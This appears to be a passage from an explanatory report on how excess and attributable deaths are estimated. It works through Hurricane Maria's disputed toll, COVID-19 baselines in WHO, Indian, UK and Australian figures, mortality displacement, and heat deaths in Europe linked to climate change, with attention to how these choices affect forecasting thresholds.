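George Washington University's model used monthly deaths from July 2010 to August 2017 and accounted for age, sex, season and the economic development of each municipality. It predicted 13,633 deaths for September 2017 through February 2018, and the registry recorded 16,608. The difference, 2,975, is the official toll, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290.

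The most recent registry study uses a simpler method. Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, compared deaths from September 13, 2017 to March 31, 2018 with deaths on the same dates a year earlier. The totals were 18,510 and 16,860, a difference of 1,650. They started the count a week before landfall to include people who died preparing for the storm.

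Using a single year as the baseline makes the result easy to check, but an unusually healthy or deadly winter in 2016–17 would distort it. Comparing totals also ignores the fall in population. Cowan and colleagues' death rates, 500.9 per 100,000 people before the storm and 567.8 after it, allow a rough correction. At the earlier rate, the smaller population would have had about 16,330 deaths, which puts the excess at about 2,180.

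### People who left the island

The largest dispute among the registry studies is about migration. Suppose 100 people normally die each month in a town, and a tenth of the residents move away after a storm. If 100 people still die there the next month, subtracting the normal toll gives an excess of zero. But only about 90 deaths would normally occur among the people who stayed, so the excess is about 10 deaths.

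George Washington University estimated that Puerto Rico's population fell by about 8% between mid-September and mid-February. The journal version of its study, by Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues (2018), *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria*, reports the results with and without an adjustment for this:

| September 2017 to February 2018 | Without adjustment for departures | With adjustment |
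| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed deaths | 16,608 | 16,608 |
| Expected deaths | 15,417 | 13,633 |
| Excess deaths (95% confidence interval) | 1,191 (836 to 1,544) | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) |

The adjustment removes 1,784 expected deaths, so it accounts for 60% of the official toll. The two intervals do not overlap. The adjusted one is slightly narrower, which suggests it does not reflect uncertainty about how many people left or how healthy they were.

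Some adjustment is clearly right, because people who had moved to Florida could not die in Puerto Rico, but critics object to its size. *Derivation of Rate Ratios*, a short analysis of the study's figures, divides the 1,784 deaths by the roughly 241,000 people who left. The result implies that, without the storm, those who left would have died at a rate 65% higher than those who stayed. This is surprising, because migrants tend to be young. In the Harvard survey, the median age was 25 for people who had left their households and 50 for those who stayed or died. However, about half of those who left because of the hurricane moved elsewhere in Puerto Rico.

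Cowan and colleagues found 126 fewer cancer deaths after the hurricane than in the same months a year earlier, while deaths from heart disease, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease rose. They suggest that cancer patients may have been especially likely to leave for treatment, which would have raised the death rate among those who left. But it would take a great many such patients to offset the low death rate of the young people who left. If those who left had the average death rate, the adjustment would have removed about 1,130 expected deaths, giving an excess of about 2,320. This calculation is rough because it uses one population figure for months when people were both leaving and returning.

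Rolke, who co-authored a rival estimate, raises two further objections. He argues that an error in the airline data used to measure migration added about 300 deaths to the estimate. He also notes that the model's expected death count for December 2017 was only 2,318, compared with 2,854 actual deaths in December 2016, and that the population would have had to shrink by about 20% to explain the difference. The second objection is weakened by the unusually high number of deaths in December 2016. The average for Decembers from 2010 to 2016 was about 2,670 deaths, according to Spagat and van Weezel's figures, and 2,318 is 13% below that.

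Rivera and Rolke estimated 1,318 excess deaths through December, with an interval of 1,069 to 1,568. They adjusted for migration too, using airline figures, but in a different way. They used the reduced population to calculate how far the death rate had risen, then calculated expected deaths as though nobody had left. In December, for example, they found a death rate 6.4% above normal, yet their cumulative excess grew by only 25 deaths that month. Because people had left, fewer ordinary deaths happened on the island, and this offset most of the additional deaths among those who stayed.

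Their method estimates how many more people died in Puerto Rico than would have died there without the storm or the departures. George Washington University's method estimates how many more of the people still on the island died than normally would have. The second estimate is closer to what most people mean by the number of deaths a hurricane caused, because the first falls by one whenever someone who left dies of old age in Florida instead of San Juan. But the second depends much more on good data about who left.

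The size of the adjustment also varies by model. *A Time Series Approach to Estimating Excess Mortality Rates in Puerto Rico* (2018), a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, estimated 1,926 excess deaths through March 2018 without a population adjustment and 2,251 with one. The adjustment added 325 deaths, less than a fifth of the number it added in George Washington University's estimate.

### Five sources of disagreement

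Comparing estimates that differ mainly in one respect gives a sense of how much each choice matters:

| Source of disagreement | Comparison | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | Certified deaths; all excess deaths, without adjustment for departures | 64; 1,191 |
| Counting window | George Washington University's adjusted model through October; December; February | 1,271; 2,098; 2,975 |
| Baseline | Spagat and van Weezel's model with the unusually deadly October of 2014; without it | 910; 970 |
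| Population | Santos-Burgoa and colleagues without adjustment for departures; with it | 1,191; 2,975 |
| Sampling error | Bottom and top of the Kishore and colleagues interval | 793; 8,498 |

The population adjustment matters more as the window gets longer. For September and October, Spagat and van Weezel found that the registry studies roughly agreed, with estimates of about 800 to 1,200. The official model's 1,271 is only slightly higher. The choice of model mattered little in those weeks because the death rate was far above normal and many people had not yet left. By the winter, the rise in the death rate was smaller and the population was much less certain. Rivera and Rolke found a detectable effect in December only with the adjustment.

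More than half of the deaths in the official toll, about 1,700, occurred from November through February. A forecasting question with a six-week window would have used a smaller toll that experts disputed much less.

### Three thresholds

Suppose forecasters had asked whether Maria killed more than 100, 1,000 or 3,000 people. The table shows the answer based on each central figure. "Uncertain" means the threshold lies inside the 95% confidence interval.

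| Estimate | Deaths | Over 100? | Over 1,000? | Over 3,000? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certified count | 64 | No | No | No |
| Spagat and van Weezel, through October | 910 | Yes | No (uncertain) | No |
| Spagat and van Weezel, through December | 920 | Yes (uncertain) | No (uncertain) | No |
| Santos-Lozada and Howard, through December | 1,139 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Santos-Burgoa and colleagues, without adjustment for departures | 1,191 | Yes | Yes (uncertain) | No |
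| Rivera and Rolke, through December | 1,318 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Government's interim estimate | 1,427 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cowan and colleagues, through March | 1,650 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Econbrowser, adjusted, through March | 2,251 | Yes | Yes | No |
| George Washington University, adjusted, through February | 2,975 | Yes | Yes | No (uncertain) |
| Kishore and colleagues, through December | 4,645 | Yes | Yes (uncertain) | Yes (uncertain) |
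| Kishore and colleagues, corrected for survivor bias | 5,740 | Yes | Yes | Yes (uncertain) |

Only the certified count is below 100 deaths. Disagreements about migration and baselines therefore hardly matter when the question is whether the storm's death toll reached 100, and the main way to get the wrong answer is to rely on death certificates.

Whether Maria's death toll passed a threshold of 1,000 depends on the study, even among registry studies that used much the same data. Spagat and van Weezel estimated 920 deaths through December, while Santos-Lozada and Howard estimated 1,139. With the official toll, the answer also depends on the deadline. That toll was below 1,000 on August 27, 2018 and above it a day later, because the government had changed its method of counting.

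Only the household survey's estimate reaches a threshold of 3,000 deaths, and the official toll falls 25 short. A slightly longer window could have changed that. The official model estimated about 440 excess deaths a month in January and February, so even a tenth of that number in March would have pushed the total over the threshold. Cowan and colleagues cite a review that put the toll through early spring at 3,000 to 3,500 after accounting for displacement. Rounding could also cause an error. NBC Bay Area reported the official estimate as "nearly 3,000", which a careless reader could take for 3,000.

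## Excess deaths over time: COVID-19 and the choice of baseline

The registry studies of Hurricane Maria projected expected deaths a few months ahead for one island. For COVID-19, statisticians had to project them several years ahead for nearly every country. The choice of baseline matters more over such long periods, and some statistical offices have since changed theirs. One change cut the estimate of the UK's excess deaths in 2023 by about two-thirds.

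### Building a baseline

A time-series estimate starts with the number of deaths from all causes in each week or month. The latest figures are always incomplete, because some deaths take months to reach the registry. For the World Health Organization (WHO), Knutson and colleagues adjusted the figures from Australia, Brazil and the United States for this delay, and left out months with very incomplete data in other countries. Even complete figures can be misleading if they use the date of registration instead of the date of death. Nafilyan (2025) explains in *Excess deaths* that most UK mortality statistics do this, so deaths seem to fall in weeks with a public holiday, when registration offices close.

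The next step is to fit a model to earlier years. The UK's Office for National Statistics, or ONS, uses one that looks roughly like this:

log(expected deaths) = log(population) + age and sex + season + trend

The population term makes the model describe death rates, so expected deaths rise when the population grows or ages. The seasonal term allows for higher mortality in winter, and the trend term for gradual changes in death rates. ONS fits the model to five years of data ending a year before the month in question, so the estimate for January 2024 uses data from February 2018 to January 2023. The one-year gap prevents a new disaster from immediately raising expected deaths. ONS then projects the model forward and subtracts expected deaths from observed deaths.

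Suppose a country has 100,000, 101,000, 102,000, 103,000 and 104,000 deaths in five successive years, then 110,000 in the sixth. Here are three reasonable baselines for the sixth year:

| Baseline | Expected deaths | Excess deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the five years | 102,000 | 8,000 |
| Level of the fifth year | 104,000 | 6,000 |
| Straight-line trend | 105,000 | 5,000 |

Using the average as the baseline counts the steady rise in deaths as part of the disaster, while using the trend assumes that deaths would have kept rising without it. The trend is usually more realistic for an aging population, but it depends heavily on the last few years. If a bad influenza season had raised the fifth year's deaths to 108,000, the fitted line would predict 108,200 for the sixth. The excess over the trend would then drop from 5,000 to 1,800, while the excess over the average would drop only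 from 8,000 to 7,200.

### The global toll

WHO's *14.9 million excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (May 2022) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, with a range of 13.3 to 16.6 million. The central estimate was 2.75 times the COVID-19 deaths that countries had reported. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) extends the period to the end of 2023 and estimates 22.1 million excess deaths, compared with 7.0 million reported COVID-19 deaths.

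WHO's estimate for the first two years also seems to have fallen. The 2026 report puts deaths at 6.2% above the expected level in 2020 and 17.9% above it in 2021, when there were 10.4 million excess deaths. These figures imply about 14 million excess deaths for the two years, nearly a million fewer than WHO announced in 2022. The new total is well within the original range, but the answer to a forecasting question with a threshold of 14.5 million would have depended on which estimate was used.

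For each reported COVID-19 death, there was nearly one additional excess death in 2020 and about nine by 2023. WHO attributes the early additional deaths largely to indirect causes, such as disrupted health care, and the later ones mostly to underreporting as countries tested less. As in New York City's first wave, the excess alone isn't enough to distinguish indirect deaths from unreported COVID-19 deaths.

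WHO is probably right that underreporting, rather than a bad baseline, explains most of the rise in the ratio. WHO estimates 3.3 million excess deaths in 2023, out of about 61 million deaths worldwide. For the ratio to have stayed at its 2020 level, the expected number of deaths would have to be about 4.5% too low, which would be a large error for a global total. But an error of just 1% would change the excess by nearly 600,000 deaths, more than all the COVID-19 deaths that countries reported that year.

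### Countries without death records

Of the 194 countries in WHO's original estimate, 84 had no usable data on total deaths during the pandemic. In WHO's African region, only 6 of 47 countries had any. Knutson and colleagues estimated deaths in the countries without usable data by multiplying expected deaths by a predicted relative rate. If a country would normally have 10,000 deaths in a month and the model predicts a death rate 8% above normal, the estimate is 800 excess deaths.

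According to WHO's *Global excess deaths associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), the predicted rate depends on a country's income level, reported COVID-19 deaths, share of tests that were positive, and containment measures. Statisticians measured how these related to excess deaths in countries with good records, then assumed the same relationships held elsewhere. WHO acknowledges that the countries without records may differ systematically in their health systems, age structure and existing diseases. Some inputs were also estimates, because the researchers filled gaps with the regional median.

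Researchers can sometimes check such an estimate with fieldwork. *High SARS-CoV-2 seroincidence but low excess COVID mortality in Sierra Leone* estimates 6,900 excess deaths (range 1,500 to 15,000) among people aged 30 and over from 2020 to 2022. WHO's model gave 7,900 (range 480 to 15,700) for all ages in 2020 and 2021. The agreement is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the model works. The estimates cover different ages and periods and have wide ranges, so they could have agreed even if the model was badly wrong.

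### India's objection

The largest dispute was over India. WHO estimated 4.74 million excess deaths there in 2020 and 2021, almost ten times the roughly 480,000 COVID-19 deaths the government had reported. Before WHO published the estimates, India's National Statistical Office (2022) told the United Nations Statistical Commission that WHO's "one size fits all" approach ignored differences between countries in demographics, containment and testing. When they came out, the Press Information Bureau's *India strongly objects to the use of mathematical models* (2022) argued that models were inappropriate because authentic data existed.

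However, WHO's figure for India relied on Indian death registrations. According to IndiaSpend's *India's Objections To WHO COVID-19 Mortality Estimates Are Misleading, Experts Say*, journalists had obtained monthly figures for 18 states, and the government had offered WHO monthly data but not supplied it. WHO scaled up the state figures using each state's usual share of national deaths. For example, if the states with data normally account for 60% of India's deaths and registered 600,000 in a month, the national estimate would be 1 million. This works only if the pandemic was about as deadly in the missing states as in the states with data.

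The health ministry had a stronger objection, reported in Udayavani's *India questions WHO's methodology to estimate COVID-19 mortalities*, that WHO's model gave two very different estimates for India, one from other countries' data and one from the 18 states. This hardly weakens the published Indian figure, which used the states' records. It is a more serious problem for the 84 countries without records, where WHO relied on data from other countries.

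India released its national death registrations for 2021 in May 2025. Rediff (2025) reports 6.95 million registered deaths in 2018, 7.64 million in 2019, 8.11 million in 2020, 10.2 million in 2021 and 8.65 million in 2022. Gupta and Banaji (2025), in *Will the Government Finally Acknowledge the Scale of India's Covid-19 Tragedy?*, assumed that registrations would have stayed at their 2019 level without the pandemic. They corrected for unregistered deaths using a national household survey in which families reported that 71.6% of deaths in 2019 had been registered. The news site Scroll instead compared 2020 and 2021 with 2018 and 2019. The table adds a third baseline, a straight line from 2019 to 2022, and applies the same correction to all three.

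| Baseline | Expected registrations, 2020–21 | Excess registrations | Excess deaths at 71.6% registration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Totals for 2018 and 2019 | 14.59 million | 3.74 million | 5.2 million |
| 2019 level in both years | 15.28 million | 3.05 million | 4.3 million |
| Straight line from 2019 to 2022 | 16.29 million | 2.04 million | 2.8 million |

The first baseline is probably too low, because registrations were already rising before the pandemic. The last is probably too high, because some of the deaths registered in 2022 may have been due to COVID-19. The share of deaths that were registered may also have changed. If officials registered 75% of deaths in 2021, for instance, Gupta and Banaji's estimate would fall by about 650,000. Gupta and Banaji think registration is more likely to have worsened, because lockdowns disrupted government offices. The fall in registered deaths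 in 2022 also suggests that the 2021 peak was mostly real, because a lasting improvement in registration would have kept the number high.

India's other official source, a sample survey of villages and urban blocks, gives 1.9 million excess deaths, according to Scroll. Gupta and Banaji distrust it because local staff could not do interviews during the 2020 lockdown or the worst wave in 2021. Even so, its figure is about four times the reported toll. India therefore had more than 1 million excess deaths, but whether it had more than 4 million depends on the baseline and the correction.

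The reported deaths also gave a misleading picture of which states were hit hardest. Gupta and Banaji found that Kerala had reported the great majority of its excess deaths as COVID-19 deaths. In Uttar Pradesh, Gujarat and Bihar, excess deaths were more than 20 times reported COVID-19 deaths. The government's 2021 Economic Survey had named these three states as the best at restricting the spread of cases.

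### The UK's revised figures

Until February 2024, ONS used the average number of deaths in five recent years as its baseline, leaving out 2020. This ignored the aging of the population. People aged 70 and over made up 11.5% of the UK population in 2006 and 13.8% in 2023. The new method uses the model described above and excludes months in which COVID-19 caused at least 15% of deaths. ONS published both sets of results:

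| Year | Excess deaths, old method | Excess deaths, new method (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 6,006 | −34,408 (−38,973 to −29,843) |
| 2020 | 84,064 | 76,412 (72,453 to 80,371) |
| 2021 | 61,907 | 55,079 (48,172 to 61,987) |
| 2022 | 38,960 | 43,456 (32,124 to 54,789) |
| 2023 | 31,442 | 10,994 (8,719 to 13,269) |

Statisticians had good reasons for the change. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to new methodology for estimating excess deaths in the UK*, Jason Oke of the University of Oxford called it "long overdue" and said the old averages had overestimated excess deaths before, during and after the pandemic. Still, the change made some people suspicious. One person filed a freedom of information request with ONS (2024), complaining that the "alarming" figures of recent years now looked "a lot less worrying" and asking whether another agency had influenced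 the decision.

The new method still involves arbitrary choices. In a discussion paper that November, ONS (2024) recalculated the 2023 figure with baselines of different lengths:

| Length of baseline | Excess deaths in 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Three years | −17,932 |
| Four years | −11,386 |
| Five years (published) | 10,994 |
| Six years | 15,417 |
| Seven years | 14,880 |

All four alternatives fall outside the published confidence interval of 8,719 to 13,269. The interval reflects uncertainty about the model's coefficients but not about how many years of data to use. ONS calls the five-year length "essentially arbitrary" and says no length is right or wrong. It is considering wider intervals that would cover a range of lengths.

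The pandemic also affects later baselines, even when its worst months are excluded. For the year up to September 20, 2024, the model predicted 444,865 deaths in England and Wales, slightly more than the 444,099 registered in the same weeks of 2020. Registered deaths in 2024 were 32,114 below the prediction, a negative excess. ONS considered this broadly consistent with that year's low age-adjusted death rate, but acknowledged that the large swing in mortality since 2019 was pushing up the projected trend.

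Further revisions are likely. In 2025, Nafilyan, who works at ONS, described plans to adjust for public holidays and use finer age groups. Other revisions correct mistakes, as in August 2024, when ONS (2024) found that it had accidentally used six years of data instead of five for some weekly estimates. A series can also stop. The health department paused its monthly reports after May 2026 because, according to OHID's *Excess mortality in England*, ONS was already publishing similar estimates. A forecasting question that relied on those reports would have lost the source needed to resolve it.

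### Models and data

Critics of excess mortality, including India's health ministry, object that it is a model, not data. They are partly right, because the expected number of deaths is always an estimate. Nafilyan accepts that there is "no single 'true' measure" of excess deaths.

The usual reply is that researchers can report several models and test each on years without a disaster, as Spagat and van Weezel did for Maria. The UK figures allow a rough version of this test. From 2011 to 2019, the old method gave an average of about 13,300 excess deaths a year, which suggests that its baseline was usually too low. The new method's average was about 2,900, but its estimates for individual years still differed from zero by about 12,500 deaths on average and 34,408 at most. Not all of this is error, because a severe influenza season causes real excess deaths.

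By this standard, the UK's excess in 2020 is beyond serious doubt, because the new estimate of 76,412 is more than twice the largest deviation in the nine earlier years. The old method's figure is only 10% higher. The 2023 estimate of 10,994 is smaller than the average deviation, so it could easily be an ordinary fluctuation. The critics' objection is therefore much stronger for 2023 than for 2020. Forecasters can run the same test before choosing a threshold, and avoid any number the method often reaches in normal years.

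### Australia's new question

The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) went further than the UK by changing what its estimates measured. Its earlier estimates compared deaths with the number expected without the pandemic, based on trends from 2013 to 2019. The ABS's *Measuring Australia's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic until December 2023* (2024) estimated 20,022 excess deaths in 2022 and 8,744 in 2023. The Actuaries Institute's *How COVID-19 Has Affected Mortality in 2020 to 2023*, which also compared deaths with the number expected without the pandemic, gives a similar estimate of 8,400 for 2023.

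In July 2026 the ABS began treating COVID-19 as a permanent cause of death when estimating how many deaths to expect. Its *Excess mortality* (2026) found 3,208 fewer deaths than expected in 2024 and 3,806 fewer in 2025, and warns against comparing these with the earlier figures. The ABS's *Excess mortality methodology* (2026) explains that COVID-19 had changed from an emergency into a continuing contributor to deaths, like influenza, and so belonged in the baseline. It adds that 2019 was too long ago to be a guide to 2024, and that mortality no longer followed a straight line.

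The new baseline covers seven years, including part of the pandemic. The ABS left out 2022 because including it made expected deaths unrealistically high, and from 2020 onward it removed weeks with unusually many or few deaths. It kept the rest of 2020, when mortality was low, because doing so did not make the predictions implausible. These choices are reasonable, but they rest partly on a judgment about which results look plausible, and someone with a stake in the answer could dispute that judgment.

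A pre-pandemic baseline gives a very different result for 2024. *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) projected the 2015 to 2019 trend forward and found 39 excess deaths per 100,000 Australians that year, or roughly 10,000 people. The ABS estimate was −3,208. Both figures can be correct, because the paper compares deaths with the number expected without the pandemic, while the ABS compares them with the number expected under recent conditions.

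Meanwhile, ABS's *Deaths due to acute respiratory infections in Australia* reports that 3,908 deaths in 2024 were attributed to COVID-19 on death certificates. The new baseline already allowed for deaths like these. An AI system that caused a steady number of deaths each year would pose the same problem. Once the baseline included several years of those deaths, the excess would show only whether the number had changed.

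### Dying from COVID-19 and dying with it

Counting COVID-19 deaths individually led to a different argument, about whether people had died "from" the virus or only "with" it. WHO's broad surveillance definition covers anyone with confirmed or probable COVID-19 who died of an illness compatible with it, unless there was a clear unrelated cause, such as an injury, or the person had fully recovered from COVID-19 before dying. Someone with cancer who died of COVID-19 counts as a COVID-19 death, even if the cancer made the infection more dangerous.

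In Australia, a death is "from" COVID-19 if the virus led directly to it, and "with" COVID-19 if the person died of something else but the virus contributed. The Australian Bureau of Statistics leaves out certificates that mention only a past infection. Deaths "from" the virus made up 99% of COVID-19-associated deaths in 2020, but only about three-quarters in 2023 (4,614 of 5,952). A forecasting question with a threshold of 5,000 deaths in 2023 would therefore have resolved differently depending on whether its criteria included deaths "with" the virus.

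Estimates of excess deaths avoid this choice because they don't depend on the recorded cause. In 2022 Australia had 20,022 excess deaths and 13,317 deaths from or with COVID-19. The difference probably includes deaths from undiagnosed COVID-19 and indirect deaths. In New South Wales in 2023, however, excess deaths were the lower figure, at 1,844 compared with 2,081 deaths from or with COVID-19. This can happen if some people who died with the virus would have died that year anyway, or if deaths from other causes fell.

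### Deaths that would have happened soon anyway

If a pandemic mostly kills people who had only months to live, fewer people than usual should die afterward. This later fall in deaths, called mortality displacement, reduces the total excess if the counting window is long enough to include it.

Chen and colleagues looked for displacement in 34 countries with good records, using data on 352 million deaths from 2015 to 2024. For each country they projected the trend from before the pandemic, added up the excess deaths from the pandemic years, and calculated what share of them a later deficit had offset. Poland had 520 excess deaths per 100,000 people from 2020 to 2022, then 110 fewer deaths than expected over the next two years:

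110 ÷ 520 = 21%

Only Poland (21%), Latvia (21%) and Greece (10%) had a statistically significant offset. Most of the other countries had no overall deficit because deaths stayed above the old trend. In Norway, Switzerland and Italy, for example, the death rate was still above that trend in 2024.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the people who died were not generally close to death already. Their data are good evidence that later deficits did not cancel most of the toll, but weaker evidence that displacement was rare. If COVID-19 and its after-effects killed as many people in 2023 as displacement removed from that year's deaths, total deaths would match the old trend and the method would detect no displacement. For people aged 85 and over, who were the most likely to be near death, the offset was significant in 10 of the 13 countries where the researchers could calculate it.

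The three positive results are also uncertain. In the model, only eight countries had a significantly rising mortality trend before the pandemic, and Greece, Latvia and Poland were among them. Extending a rising trend to 2024 gives a high number of expected deaths, so actual deaths could fall below it even without displacement. Chen and colleagues got similar results with other statistical models, but those models were also based on the 2015–2019 trend.

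Whether displacement matters for a forecasting question depends on the period over which deaths are counted. Poland's cumulative excess was 520 deaths per 100,000 people at the end of 2022 and 413 at the end of 2024. A question about how many people the pandemic had killed by the end of 2022 should use the first figure, because someone who would otherwise have died in 2024 was still killed by it. The second figure is better for a question about the pandemic's net effect on deaths over five years.

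## Calculating deaths from exposure: heat waves and radiation

Excess-death estimates start from the number of people who died. Researchers who already know how a hazard affects the risk of death can instead start from people's exposure, such as the temperature or the dose of radiation, and calculate how many deaths it should have caused. This method can produce a toll within days, and it works for hazards too weak to cause a visible excess of deaths, but nobody may ever be able to check the result.

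### Why death certificates miss heat

Death certificates rarely give heat as the main cause, according to Keating (2026) in *Q&A*, an article for the climate website Carbon Brief. Hot weather strains the heart and kidneys and worsens chronic illness, so the certificate usually names a heart attack or kidney failure. According to Skeptical Science's *How many people does heat actually kill?*, doctors blame heat only in extreme cases, such as a patient with a body temperature of 106°F (41°C). If someone dies of a heart attack on an 85°F (29°C) day, no medical examiner will attribute the death to the weather.

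Subtracting expected deaths from observed deaths can instead overstate the number of heat deaths. Spain had 21,096 more deaths than expected from June to August 2022, according to *Mortality in Catalonia during the summer of 2022*. ISGlobal's *Over 62,700 Deaths Associated with Record-breaking Heat During the Summer of 2024* (2025) attributes only 12,135 deaths in Spain in the summer of 2022 to heat. COVID-19 was also circulating, and the subtraction cannot separate deaths from COVID-19 from deaths from heat.

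### From temperature to deaths

An exposure-response curve shows how the risk of death changes with temperature. Researchers fit the curve to years of daily temperatures and deaths in a city, adjusting for the season, the day of the week and long-term trends. They also allow for delay, since heat can kill people days later. Deaths usually rise in both cold and hot weather, and the temperature at which the risk is lowest is called the minimum mortality temperature. The relative risk (RR) on a hot day is the death rate at that day's temperature divided by the rate at the minimum mortality temperature.

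Suppose a city's minimum mortality temperature is 20°C. On a day that averages 30°C, the curve gives a relative risk of 1.25, and 100 people die. The attributable fraction is the share of those deaths in excess of what would have occurred at 20°C:

(RR − 1) ÷ RR = 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2

100 deaths × 0.2 = 20 heat deaths

The formula divides by RR because the 100 deaths already include those from heat. Without the heat, 80 people would have died (80 × 1.25 = 100), so the heat killed 20. Taking 25% of the 100 deaths would give 25, which is too many. The calculation cannot show which 20 of the 100 people the heat killed.

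Researchers repeat this for every day above the minimum, usually by age group, and add up the results. Mildly warm days can contribute more deaths than heat waves because there are more of them. If the same city had three days like the one above, they would account for 60 heat deaths. Thirty mildly warm days with a relative risk of 1.05 and 84 deaths each would add 120. A toll for "the heat wave" and a toll for "heat this summer" can therefore differ several-fold even if both use the same curve.

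### Europe's revised tolls

ISGlobal used this method to estimate 62,775 heat deaths in 32 European countries between June 1 and September 30, 2024. It also recalculated its figures for the two previous summers:

| Summer | First estimate | Revised estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 61,672 | 67,873 |
| 2023 | More than 47,000 | 50,798 |

The first figure for 2022 comes from *Heat-related mortality in Europe during the summer of 2022*. The researchers first fitted their curves to weekly death records, but later found that this underestimated heat deaths by 5% to 20%, and they used daily records for the revision. Weekly averages can hide the effect of the hottest days, because a week with two dangerously hot days and five mild ones looks only moderately warm.

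The revised total for 2022 is well within the original 95% confidence interval of 37,643 to 86,807. But a question with a threshold of 65,000 deaths would have resolved no on the first estimate and yes on the second. The two totals also cover slightly different areas, because the original included 35 countries. Germany's estimate rose by 18% and Italy's by 4%.

### How many heat deaths were due to climate change

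In September 2025, researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine published a heat death toll for the summer that had just ended. The Grantham Institute's *Summer heat deaths in 854 European cities more than tripled* (2025) estimated 24,404 deaths from June to August and attributed 16,469 of them (68%) to climate change. The researchers had no death records for that summer, so they combined its temperatures with exposure-response curves and death rates from earlier years.

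They began by calculating deaths due to heat, as in the example above. Then they estimated how much human-caused warming had raised temperatures in each city, subtracted that from every day's temperature, and repeated the calculation. The difference between the two results is the number of deaths due to warming.

Suppose the example city would have been 2.5°C cooler without climate change. At 27.5°C, the relative risk might be 1.10, so 88 people would have died instead of 100:

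| | Temperature | Relative risk | Deaths | Heat deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With warming | 30°C | 1.25 | 100 | 20 |
| Without warming | 27.5°C | 1.10 | 88 | 8 |
| Difference | 2.5°C | | 12 | 12 |

Warming accounts for a quarter of the 10°C between that day's temperature and the minimum-mortality temperature, but for 12 of the 20 heat deaths (60%), because the curve gets steeper as temperatures rise.

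The estimate of heat deaths can be wrong for several reasons. The curves use data up to 2019, so they will overestimate deaths if people have since adapted to heat and underestimate them if the population has become frailer. Only 232 of the 854 cities supplied the daily death records behind the curves, and a statistical model predicted the curves for the rest from each city's region and characteristics. The researchers also assumed a constant daily death rate, although deaths rise in a heat wave. In the example, applying the attributable fraction to the usual 80 deaths instead of the actual 100 would give 16 heat deaths instead of 20.

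The share due to warming is also uncertain. Climate models tend to underestimate how fast Europe is warming, and using only observed temperature trends raised the share from 68% to 77%, or 18,825 deaths. Warming also prevents some deaths on cool summer days, and including those days reduced the number of deaths due to climate change from 16,469 to 11,827. The lower figure is a net count, like excess deaths, while the higher one includes only the additional deaths from heat.

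The published version of the study barely changed the central estimates. Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026), in *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, put the 2025 toll at 24,572, with 68% still due to warming. But the 95% interval for that share widened from 64–71% to 56–77%, because the new version fully accounted for the uncertainty about how much each city had warmed. The estimates for individual cities changed much more than the total. Madrid's rose from 423 to 544, while London's fell from 458 to 416.

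Even the original number appears in different versions. The rapid report gives 16,469 deaths due to climate change in its summary and 16,496 in its results table. Eos (2025), a science magazine, printed both 16,469 and 16,649 in the same article.

The share due to warming also depends on what researchers mean by it. Keating reports that the first study of this kind attributed 506 of 735 deaths in Paris during the 2003 heat wave to climate change (69%), and 64 of 315 in London (20%). Barnes and colleagues estimate 30% for Paris and 36% for London. The earlier study calculated how much more likely warming had made such a deadly summer. If warming tripled the likelihood, two-thirds of the deaths would be attributed to it. Barnes and colleagues calculate how many fewer people would have died if the same summer had been cooler. Anyone estimating AI's share of deaths from cyberattacks would face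 the same choice, because AI could make attacks more frequent or more harmful.

### Comparing the calculations with recorded deaths

Official estimates of heat deaths in 2025 were lower than the calculated ones. Barnes and colleagues calculated 416 deaths in London and 544 in Madrid. They cite official estimates of 317 for London, from the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), and 451 for Madrid, from Spain's monitoring system. The London estimates are compatible, since UKHSA's interval of 139 to 495 includes 416. The gap was wider for England. According to an opinion article in The Spectator, a model based on past summers predicted 3,039 heat deaths there in 2025, but UKHSA found 1,504 when it analyzed death registrations.

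In a follow-up study, *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe in summer 2026*, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues (2026) estimate 50,391 heat deaths in the same 854 cities in summer 2026, 65% of them due to warming. They describe this as more than double the 2025 toll, but the 2026 figure uses newer population and mortality data than the 2025 figure. With the older data, the 2026 estimate is 45,492, about 85% higher than in 2025.

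Several governments published their own estimates for 2026. These cover whole countries, so the last column below scales them down to the share of the population living in the cities that Barnes and colleagues studied.

| Country and period | Official estimate | Barnes and colleagues, cities only | Share of population covered | Official estimate × share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France, June 17 to July 2 | 5,764 | 2,305 | 30% | 1,729 |
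| UK, June 21 to 28 (official figure for England and Wales) | 2,124 | 1,375 | 50% | 1,062 |
| Germany, May to August (official figure for April 6 to September 6) | 16,000 | 6,477 | 30% | 4,800 |
| Spain, June to August | 5,123 | 6,824 | 40% | 2,049 |

Barnes and colleagues call the official numbers "broadly consistent" with theirs. That is fair for France, the UK and Germany, where their estimates are about a third higher than the scaled official figures, a gap that makes sense because cities are hotter than the countryside. But the description is too generous for Spain, where they estimate more deaths in cities with 40% of the population than the government reported for the entire country. One possible reason is that they count heat deaths on every day above the minimum mortality temperature, while official systems often count only those during heat waves.

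A reasonable total can also hide large errors for individual countries. Another rapid model estimated 20,390 deaths across Europe for June 22 to 28, 2026. Scaled to the 854 cities, this is about 8,200, close to the 9,585 that Barnes and colleagues calculated for the same week. But the model estimated only 862 deaths in the UK, according to Redmond-King's *European heatwave*, while UKHSA estimated 2,124 in England and Wales alone over nearly the same days.

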